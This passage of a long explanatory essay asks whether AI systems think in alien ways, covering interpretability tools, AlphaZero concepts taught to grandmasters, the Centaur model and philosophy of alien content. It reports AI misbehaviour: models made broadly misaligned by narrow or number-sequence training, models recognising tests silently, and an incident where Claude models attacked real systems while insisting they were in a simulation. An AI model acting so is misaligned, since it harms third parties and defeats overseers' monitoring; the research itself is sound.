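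Other language models use geometry. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a generalized helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. Roughly speaking, height can track a number's size, while the direction a step faces can track something that repeats, such as the last digit. To add two numbers, the models combine their positions using the "Clock" algorithm. On a dial with ten hours, for example, moving the hand 6 steps from zero and then 9 more leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model converts months to numbers and adds them.

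These methods are unfamiliar, but people can understand them once someone has found them. Parts of them are even familiar, since people estimate sums by rounding, and many have memorized the one-digit addition table, as the model has. People are also bad at explaining their own skills. Most English speakers say "big red bus" rather than "red big bus" but can't state the rule. The model's false report is still more troubling than its unfamiliar methods, because a developer who asks a model how it reached a decision may get an account of how a person would have reached it.

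The same tracing method also revealed steps that look human. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. In another test, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", and features for that word were active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model also used the same core features to find the opposite of "small" in several languages.

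These examples are all selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method probably also makes the model look more human than it is, because researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, which is easier when the feature matches a human idea. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and newer models may work differently.

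### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

A machine might also have ideas that no person has had. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, is a good place to look for them because it plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the program's network and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

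AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They wrote the network's internal activity at each move as a list of numbers, *z*, and looked for another list, *v*, that separated the two continuations:

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected), at every move compared

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Many lists could satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. Each *v* is a candidate concept, something AlphaZero's preferred play contains more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

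Schut and colleagues filtered out candidates that were useless or already known. To test for usefulness, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in the relevant positions, and checked whether it improved after training on examples of the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each *v* that passed from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and from its activity on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

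Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the continuations and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward.

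In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king. In one line of play, White could then give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Chess players knew each part of this plan, but the combination went against their usual principles.

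The experiment was small, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have encouraged players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated computer games could have tested this. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but then chose another. The scores may therefore understate what they had learned.

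The study is good evidence that a machine can have ideas that are new to experts but that they can learn. It couldn't have found ideas that nobody can learn, because the researchers discarded candidates that failed the teaching test. Most of the discarded candidates were probably noise or applied to only one position. Even the successful concepts were hard to describe. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, though a player who scored 0 out of 4 on it before the lesson scored 2 out of 4 afterwards.

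AlphaZero's chess is partly familiar too. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that its network contained enough information to recover many human chess concepts accurately, although its training did not encourage humanlike play. People and AlphaZero seem to have arrived at some of the same ideas because they were learning the same game.

### Narrow training with broad effects

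Language models can also learn in ways that people do not. The best-known case is the insecure-code experiment, which Marks and colleagues explain with their persona model. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and calls the effect emergent misalignment. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered, without comment, with code that contained a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another GPT-4o to score the answers for harm.

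The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original gave none. Some answers recommended that AIs enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Removing a model's safeguards had a different effect. Models that the researchers trained to accept harmful requests did not become broadly malicious, while the models trained on insecure code typically kept refusing openly harmful requests.

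Training on number sequences can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations often included numbers with dark associations, such as 666. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction, and it too gave misaligned answers, especially when the format of the questions resembled that of the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) used number sequences from a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, and excluded every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

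People don't learn like this. A programmer who is paid to write careless code doesn't usually start praising dictators, and nobody becomes cruel by reading a cruel person's list of random-looking numbers. But the models' resulting behaviour resembles that of human villains. Betley and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and others that fits the persona model. Training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, and the feature then became active on unrelated questions.

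To test whether the effect depends on post-training, Betley and colleagues took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on the same insecure code. It also gave misaligned answers, but it answered everything in code, so it was hard to tell bad intentions from bad programming.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why narrow training damages a model's alignment more on some questions than on others. A model's internal activity on a question before the training helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and did not find a strong example.

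This work raises a practical problem for alignment, since people may not foresee what a model will learn from harmless-looking data. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so the work doesn't show that models have acquired a hidden one. They also warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. The effect seems fairly easy to undo, as they cite findings that a small amount of further training on good examples notably reduces it, even when those examples come from a different field.

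### Brilliant at mathematics, weaker at unfamiliar games

In people, abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve research-level mathematics problems can usually work out the rules of a simple game. AI developers can't rely on this in their systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That month, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on a test of small interactive environments, all of which humans can solve.

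The second score does not by itself prove that the model reasons in an alien way. It came from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that shows a model the state of the environment and carries out its moves. With another harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working context, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. The Standard figure is fairer for comparing companies, but the gap shows how much a weakness can depend on the software around a model.

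The profile also changes quickly. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. If a low score revealed a basic difference between human and machine thought, then within six months either that difference shrank a great deal or developers found a way around it, and the scores don't show which.

Uneven abilities also have ordinary causes. A model may have had far more training on one kind of task than another, and it is easier to train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. A pocket calculator's abilities are very uneven too, yet its workings are well understood. We would learn just as little about how a system thinks from perfectly even abilities, since two systems can reach the same score by different methods.

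The scores do show that experience with people is a poor guide to what an AI can do. People who see a model fail at an easy game may wrongly assume that it could not break into a bank's computers. They may also trust a model with a simple job because it can prove a hard theorem, and then find that it does the job badly.

### A model that predicts human choices

The strongest claim of similarity to human thinking comes from psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur to predict what people do in experiments. They started from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. They left Llama's weights unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones.

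They held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. Before each choice, Centaur assigned a probability, *p*, to the option the person went on to choose, and the researchers calculated:

error = average of −ln(p)

Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. The corresponding errors were 0.44, 0.56 and 0.58, while a coin toss between two options gives 0.69. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

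Centaur also predicted people's choices in experiments it had not seen. One training experiment used a story about spaceships searching for treasure, and Centaur still predicted choices well when a new version used magic carpets instead. It predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although the researchers had left studies of logical reasoning out of its training. In another test, it correctly predicted 64% of people's moves in economic games but only 35% of an artificial player's.

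Critics question whether Centaur understands the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and changed the text. In one version, they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. A system that followed instructions would have predicted only J. Centaur kept predicting what the original participants had done, and it still beat the psychological models on all four tasks. Even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of past choices, Centaur beat those models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

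This is a serious problem for the claim that Centaur simulates a person reading instructions, but it's less clear that Centaur made a mistake. The text still recorded participants' earlier choices, and if those choices plainly didn't follow the instruction to choose J, a good predictor should have predicted that later choices wouldn't either. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

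Other tests found that Centaur lacks human limits. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that simple changes to an experiment make the model behave in wildly implausible ways because it has none of the basic constraints on human cognition. People decide with limited memory and attention, so a model without those limits may use a different method even when it makes the same choices.

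The deeper dispute is whether predicting a mind explains it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's supporters assume that matching behaviour indicates a matching process. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same technique could fit data unrelated to human thought. Similarly, a table of past tides can predict the next high tide without representing the moon's gravity.

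Binz and colleagues say the next step is turning Centaur into a finished theory of the mind, and they show how the model could help. In an experiment where people chose between products based on expert ratings, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simpler theory didn't. This led them to a revised theory that people could understand and that fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

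Centaur is therefore only weak evidence that machines think like people. Even an AI that thought very differently from people would have reason to become good at predicting them if its training rewarded that or it needed to negotiate with them.

### Comparing networks with brains

Brain scans make it possible to compare more than behaviour. Binz and colleagues used scans of blood flow in the brains of 94 people, recorded while each person made 300 choices. They gave Centaur the same task and fitted an equation that predicted activity in each brain region from Centaur's internal activity, using two blocks of scans to fit it and a third to test it. Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. Learning to predict people's choices had apparently made its internal activity more like their brain activity.

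In a second comparison, with five people who each read 1,000 short sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was much smaller, at 0.007 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. The advantage was barely significant when the researchers pooled all the network's layers, and not significant in any single layer. They mainly wanted to check whether the extra training had damaged the existing match with the brain, and found that it had not.

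Such matches are hard to interpret. A network and a brain may both register that a player has just won, which can let an equation relate their activity even if they do entirely different things with the information. A match in part of the activity also leaves the rest unexplained. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothesis that features shared by separately trained networks are especially likely to match human brain activity, while features found in only one network need not. If so, a network could resemble the brain on average and still contain much that has no counterpart there.

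### Which meaning of "alien" fits?

Of the four meanings that Pierucci and colleagues distinguish, alien abilities have the best support. GPT-6 Astra's scores establish an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses, whatever its cause. AlphaZero supports the claim that, at least in chess, machines can have ideas that are new to people but that people can learn. The arithmetic circuits are a related example, since they combine familiar components into unfamiliar methods.

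The evidence for alien goals is much weaker. Emergent misalignment shows that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, but the behaviour is recognisably human. People have thought of enslaving each other for thousands of years, so a model that recommends enslaving humanity is not evidence of alien goals, though it is dangerous if it has the power to act on the idea.

None of these studies found a concept that people cannot form, but they were poorly suited to finding one. The researchers who studied AlphaZero kept only concepts that a student could learn, and Anthropic's tracing gave little insight into most of the prompts it was tried on. The parts that the researchers could not explain may be noise, faults in the tools or ordinary complexity, but some could be distinctions for which people have no concept.

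## Can people understand a mind whose concepts they lack?

If a model does use distinctions for which people have no concept, its developers might still learn them, describe them roughly or keep track of them by their effects. Philosophers of language have long asked how anyone could interpret a speaker who divides up the world differently. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask this about machines. (Metasemantics is the study of what makes words mean what they do.)

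### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody can work out why. Analysts feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records into a program. It picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as signs of one crucial factor. The factor might be a known parasite that thrives in certain weather, or a disease that nobody has named yet. But it might be a kind of cause that fits no human category, in which case the content of the program's output (what it means) would be alien.

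An AI that writes in plain English may still be using concepts people lack. A credit-scoring program that prints "Lucie is high risk" could be reporting a statistical category that only partly overlaps with what a banker means by risk. Cappelen and Dever think we need an argument, not just familiar words, to conclude that an output means what it would mean coming from a person.

Translation can't solve the problem, because a translator pairs a foreign expression with a familiar one that has the same content, and here no familiar expression does. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson described how someone might translate an unknown language by observing what its speakers do and working out what they believe and want. Cappelen and Dever doubt that this method always produces a translation. An observer could see that a machine was sorting objects intelligently and still have no category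 that matched the way it sorted them. The method also works only if the speakers have beliefs and desires, and a machine may have neither.

They suggest two remedies. The first, bridging, means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one without being identical to it. Sometimes the two overlap, as when a description of a painting conveys part of what the painting shows. In other cases, a bridge can connect different kinds of content. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, but a listener who could only understand statements could treat every "ouch" as the statement "I am in pain". She would miss something about the word, but she would still know when the speaker was hurt and needed help.

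The other remedy, integration, means acquiring the alien content. Suppose an AI flashes a red light whenever it detects a certain feature, and people introduce the word "gloobish" for that feature. If "gloobish" just means "whatever makes the red light flash", people have gained very little. Similarly, someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and still not know what those words mean. Integration succeeds only if "gloobish" comes to mean the feature itself, with the AI only determining which feature that is. People already rely on experts in this way when they talk about elms without being able to recognize one. Cappelen and Dever are unsure that this would work with an AI, because relying on an expert may involve respecting what the expert knows, and an AI may not know things in that sense.

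People can also learn a category from examples, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's plans. But those plans combined chess ideas the players already had, so their success doesn't show that people could learn a concept with no familiar parts.

People may also find meaning where there is none. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that rocks have no beliefs or intentions, the owner replies that rocks mean things differently, through the position of their quartz crystals. To rule out such cases, Cappelen and Dever ask what contents are for, such as explaining actions or guiding decisions, and whether the proposed content could do that. The position of the crystals explains no actions and guides no decisions, whereas a pattern that changed which loans a program approved might. They are fairly optimistic about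 AI because people build it for recognizable jobs, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones. They conclude that AI could have alien contents but that people could find ways to communicate with it. They call much of their work exploratory, and it shows at most that alien content is possible.

### Can an AI obey a rule against harm without the concept of harm?

In a 1942 story, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced a law that forbids robots from injuring humans or, through inaction, letting them come to harm. Cappelen and Dever point out that an AI must have the concepts of injury and harm to be given exactly this law. If it lacks them, its developers can't tell it what the law forbids. They could instead look for a corresponding concept that the AI does have, checking whether its content depends on facts about human flourishing and whether it plays a role similar to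 that of injury or harm.

An AI's version of a human concept might match the original in every case that anyone tests but differ elsewhere. Suppose an AI's closest concept to harm was "whatever makes people bleed, complain or go to hospital". That covers most harm, but it leaves out a drug that makes people contented and helpless. This gap is easy to find because the AI's concept is easy to state. If people couldn't state the concept, they wouldn't know where to look for gaps.

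Developers can reward a system for acceptable behaviour without stating the law. A dog can learn not to bite without a concept of harm. But a dog that has learned only this may still knock over a toddler, and a trained AI could have similar gaps.

This problem is probably less serious for language models than for the machines in Cappelen and Dever's examples. A language model learns from an enormous record of how people use the word "harm", so it is likely to form something close to the human concept, though having the concept wouldn't make it obey the law.

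### Finding a representation before knowing what it means

Interpretability is research that tries to find out what a model's internal representations are and what they do. An internal representation is a pattern of activity inside a model that tracks something and affects what the model does. Pierucci and colleagues call the distinctions that a given model represents and uses M. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have, such as sentiment, location or refusal. The rest is X:

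X = M − H

They call the members of X xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". Nothing in this definition guarantees that X has any members.

Researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside models, but Pierucci and colleagues argue that most methods look for familiar concepts. A researcher typically chooses a property such as truthfulness, collects examples with and without it, and searches for a pattern that separates them. This kind of search would find only familiar concepts even if the model also had concepts that people lack.

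Their alternative is to locate a representation first and worry about its meaning later. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs across many contexts and then test whether it affects what the model does. If *Z* is the pattern's strength and *Y* is some measurable result, such as whether the model refuses a request, they would check whether:

P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + δ)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*))

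Here "do" means that the researchers set the pattern's strength themselves instead of waiting for it to vary, and δ is the amount they add. Suppose a model refuses 10% of a set of requests, and strengthening the pattern raises this to 40%. The researchers would also make random changes of the same size. If those left the refusal rate near 10%, it would be hard to attribute the increase to general disruption.

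They would then have to repeat the test on fresh data, because if they had compared 10,000 combinations of patterns and results, about ten would show, by chance alone, an effect expected only once in 1,000 tries. The intervention is also essential, because a pattern can match a recognizable concept and still have very little effect. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others in which features that tracked recognizable properties of the input had limited influence on the model's computation.

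A pattern that passes these tests is a candidate for X if every available method of interpreting it gives weak or unstable results. Researchers could still learn which inputs activate it, which other patterns resemble it and what happens when they suppress it.

Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples of xeno-representations. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late step that changes a program's result, and a picture whose most striking object turns out to be part of the background. In each case, someone has to revise an expectation, but the feature might track something more precise that people have no concept for. Another example, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share some aspect of their spelling. Pierucci and colleagues say that people could describe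 this one completely, so it isn't clear why it counts as a xeno-representation.

The echoid shows how much the definition of H depends on the word "adequately". People can describe many things for which they have no ready-made concept, and they also invent concepts. Physicists introduced the concept of entropy in the nineteenth century, so a researcher in 1800 who found a pattern that tracked it would have had to put the pattern in X. Because people can invent new concepts, a candidate could only be classed as xeno provisionally. A good interpretation would remove it from X, but failing to find one might only mean that nobody had thought of it yet.

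Even so, it would be useful to locate patterns inside a model before anyone can interpret them. Researchers test for dangers they can name, such as deception or power-seeking, but a model's behaviour could depend on a distinction that nobody thought to test for. If researchers found that a pattern reliably preceded harmful actions, they could monitor it without understanding it. Their control would be less secure than if they understood the pattern, because they couldn't predict what it would do in a new situation or what else suppressing it would disrupt.

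### Why counting possible concepts doesn't settle the matter

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a network has more possible distinctions than people have descriptions. A network with two units, each either on or off, has four states: both off, both on, only the first on, and only the second on. They call any set of states a property. For example, "the first unit is on" covers two of the four states. Each state is either in a set or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties.

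Ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A keyboard with 100 characters can produce only about 10²⁰⁰ different texts of up to 100 characters. Even if each text described a different property, they would cover fewer than one property in 10¹⁰⁸.

Each of these properties still has a complete description, a list of 1,024 yes-or-no answers. For a stronger result, Pierucci and colleagues treat a unit's activity as a quantity that can take infinitely many values. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. All finite texts can be put in a numbered list, but the properties of an infinite set of states can't, so some properties have no finite description. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so this applies only to an idealized network. For actual networks, the argument shows that most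 properties have no description short enough to be useful.

None of this shows which properties a trained model uses. Ten light switches also have about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ properties, so having that many is not evidence of alien concepts. Almost all of the properties are arbitrary lists of states, and a network's wiring can make most of them hard to use. For example, a further unit that switches on when a weighted sum of the ten units' signals passes a threshold can pick out at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, of the properties, whatever its weights. Networks with more layers can pick out more, but training favours the ones that help reduce error.

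As with the number of possible minds, we can learn little about what training will produce by counting possibilities, and Pierucci and colleagues accept this. Their argument does show that we can't assume human descriptions cover everything a network could represent, but even if it is right, X could have a million members or none.

### Reading the words a model could say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a tool that identifies some of the concepts a model is using before it writes them down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of slopes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers made a small change to *h* in their calculations and worked out how much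 this would change the list at the final layer. They averaged the effects over 1,000 passages of text to get a table, *J*. The model already has a table, *W*, that turns its final list into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Leaving out some rescaling, the lens combines them:

word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

The highest-scoring words are those that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many passages picks out what the model is disposed to write in general, not just what the activity leads it to write in one passage.

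When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They then replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the substitute in 70% of trials. The lens also worked on arithmetic, showing 21, then 42 and then 49 at successively later layers as Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

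Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that a small number of these word patterns can reproduce "J-space". Typically about 25 of the patterns are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Yet they matter a great deal for reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers used a different method to find the model's full representation of an unstated step, such as the spider, and split it into the parts inside and outside J-space. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger part outside. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering J-space.

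The model can do many things without J-space. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. When they suppressed the strongest word patterns, it could still classify text and answer simple factual questions, but at the heaviest setting it failed almost all the questions that needed an unstated step. Anthropic says in its summary that the model still interacted normally.

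These results are encouraging for people who hope to understand AI, since much of the model's flexible reasoning seems to use concepts that have words. But the lens could find only words, because it scores only single vocabulary entries. It can therefore miss a concept that takes several entries to express, and a concept that people lack could at best show up as a group of loosely related words. Swaps involving small numbers often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles these numbers outside J-space or represents them in a form that the lens doesn't match.

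When the researchers broke the activity down into features with another tool, those outside J-space mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the remaining 90% of the activity consists of alien thoughts. Outsiders can try the lens on openly available models, and *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, works through a small example on one.

### Translating activity into sentences

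Another tool describes a model's activity in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as:

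share recovered = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. The systems they tested reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have already helped developers find a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had come to treat the user as a native Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers then looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some. It helped that the tool didn't need a question, because nobody was likely to ask the model whether it thought the user was Russian.

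They also found signs that the model sometimes recognized a test without mentioning it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts had at least one description that referred to being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this itself. In a sample of real coding sessions, the rate was 4%. The rate on tests fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the questions more realistic, as one would expect if the tool were tracking something real. But they can't observe the model's beliefs directly, so they can't check whether any one description is right. They recommend using the rates to compare tests, not to estimate how confident the model was that it was being tested.

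The tool also produces false claims. When it processed a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. These findings come from claims about the text, which the researchers could check, and may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

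The training doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable. The researchers first taught the describing copy to write ordinary summaries. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers found little sign of a hidden code in the finished systems. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. If the choice of words had carried hidden information, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction.

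The unrecovered 20–40% could have ordinary causes, since descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 word fragments and neither copy does its job perfectly. The gap therefore doesn't establish that human language can't express part of the model's activity. If the model did use an alien concept, the tool would still describe it in human words. In Cappelen and Dever's terms, it would build a bridge, and a reader might not notice that the fluent description was only an approximation.

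### What written reasoning reveals

The easiest way to follow a model's reasoning is still to read its chain of thought. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less than it used to, partly because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed J-space in one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They think the written steps replaced intermediate results the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

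If so, a model that can hold more results internally needs to write down less, and people who read its chain of thought will see less of its reasoning. In the arithmetic example, someone who saw only the answer, 49, would not know that the model had reached 21 and 42 first. Tools like the lens might help recover the unwritten reasoning, but so far they recover only part of it, and their output is harder to check than a written argument.

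Written reasoning can also mislead. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers was an early example, and a more serious one came in 2026. In several cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real systems belonging to other organizations. According to Pierucci and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation even as it came across substantial evidence that it wasn't.

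Anthropic tried making it clearer to the model that the systems it was attacking were real, but this didn't reliably stop the attacks. This suggests that the model didn't attack them only because it believed they were fake. The company revised its earlier interpretation and warned against inferring what Claude "believed" solely from its chain of thought. Another model in the investigation decided that it was in a complete replica of the internet, which Anthropic described as reasoning biased towards a conclusion that let it continue the task. Interpretability tools gave weak evidence that some of the models' statements were more confident than their internal state, or inconsistent with it.

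This doesn't prove that the models were lying. A model could have held a mistaken belief too firmly for new evidence to change it, or its written statements might have had little to do with its actions. Pierucci and colleagues don't present the incident as evidence of a xeno-representation. "I am in a simulation" is an easy thought to understand, but the investigators still couldn't establish whether anything like it had guided the models' actions.

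## Does unlike thinking make AI dangerous?

A mind can be unreadable without being dangerous. Nobody knows what an octopus is thinking, for example, but octopuses do not threaten humanity. Premise 4, that some minds unlike ours would end humanity or permanently take away its future, therefore needs separate arguments.

### A second species

Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote the report on scheming, gives what he considers the most succinct argument for AI risk in the opening essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. His only premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and he concludes, "That's scary." By analogy, he says that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

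He admits that this argument is "very far from airtight logic" and uses it to prompt an intuition. The premise is only that people couldn't stop the new species if it wanted something that conflicted with human interests, not that it would want such a thing. People also have the advantage, which chimpanzees never had, of building the other species.

Humans are among chimpanzees' closest living relatives, yet they have endangered chimpanzees, largely by hunting them and clearing their forests. The harm came from a more powerful species wanting the same land, and had little to do with strangeness.

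Carlsmith also discusses two documentaries about people who sought out wild animals. Craig Foster, a filmmaker, befriended an octopus off South Africa, and she eventually sat on his chest. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, until a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. A bear is far more like a person than an octopus is, but only the octopus was weak enough for the man who sought it out to overpower.

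One of the men who cleaned up the site where a bear killed Timothy Treadwell thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects the opposite problem with AIs, which will be wearing human costumes. Developers train them to seem human, and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are. If so, the ways AIs differ from humans are dangerous partly because people may not notice them.

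### Can a very intelligent AI have any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in a 2012 paper, offers a reason to think that a powerful AI's interests might conflict with ours. According to the thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal (something it wants for its own sake). Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate this with chess computers, which differ greatly in ability but all have the same goal.

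Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at finding means to an end. A paperclip maker that became more intelligent in this sense would be better at finding ways to make paperclips, but no more likely to question whether they are worth making.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a "switcheroo" that makes hostile AI seem more probable than the original arguments justify. The criticism is fair, because Bostrom's arguments show that intelligent machines aren't guaranteed to be moral, but they don't show how often training would produce an immoral one. Similarly, the number of possible minds doesn't show which ones training will produce.

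In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung offers evidence from reinforcement learning, where developers can choose almost any scoring rule and train a system to excel at satisfying it. They can even do this by accident, as with videogame programs that go in circles to collect points. Dung leaves open whether this would also work for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs. If developers could teach some of those abilities only to systems with certain goals, intelligence and goals would not be fully independent.

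### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

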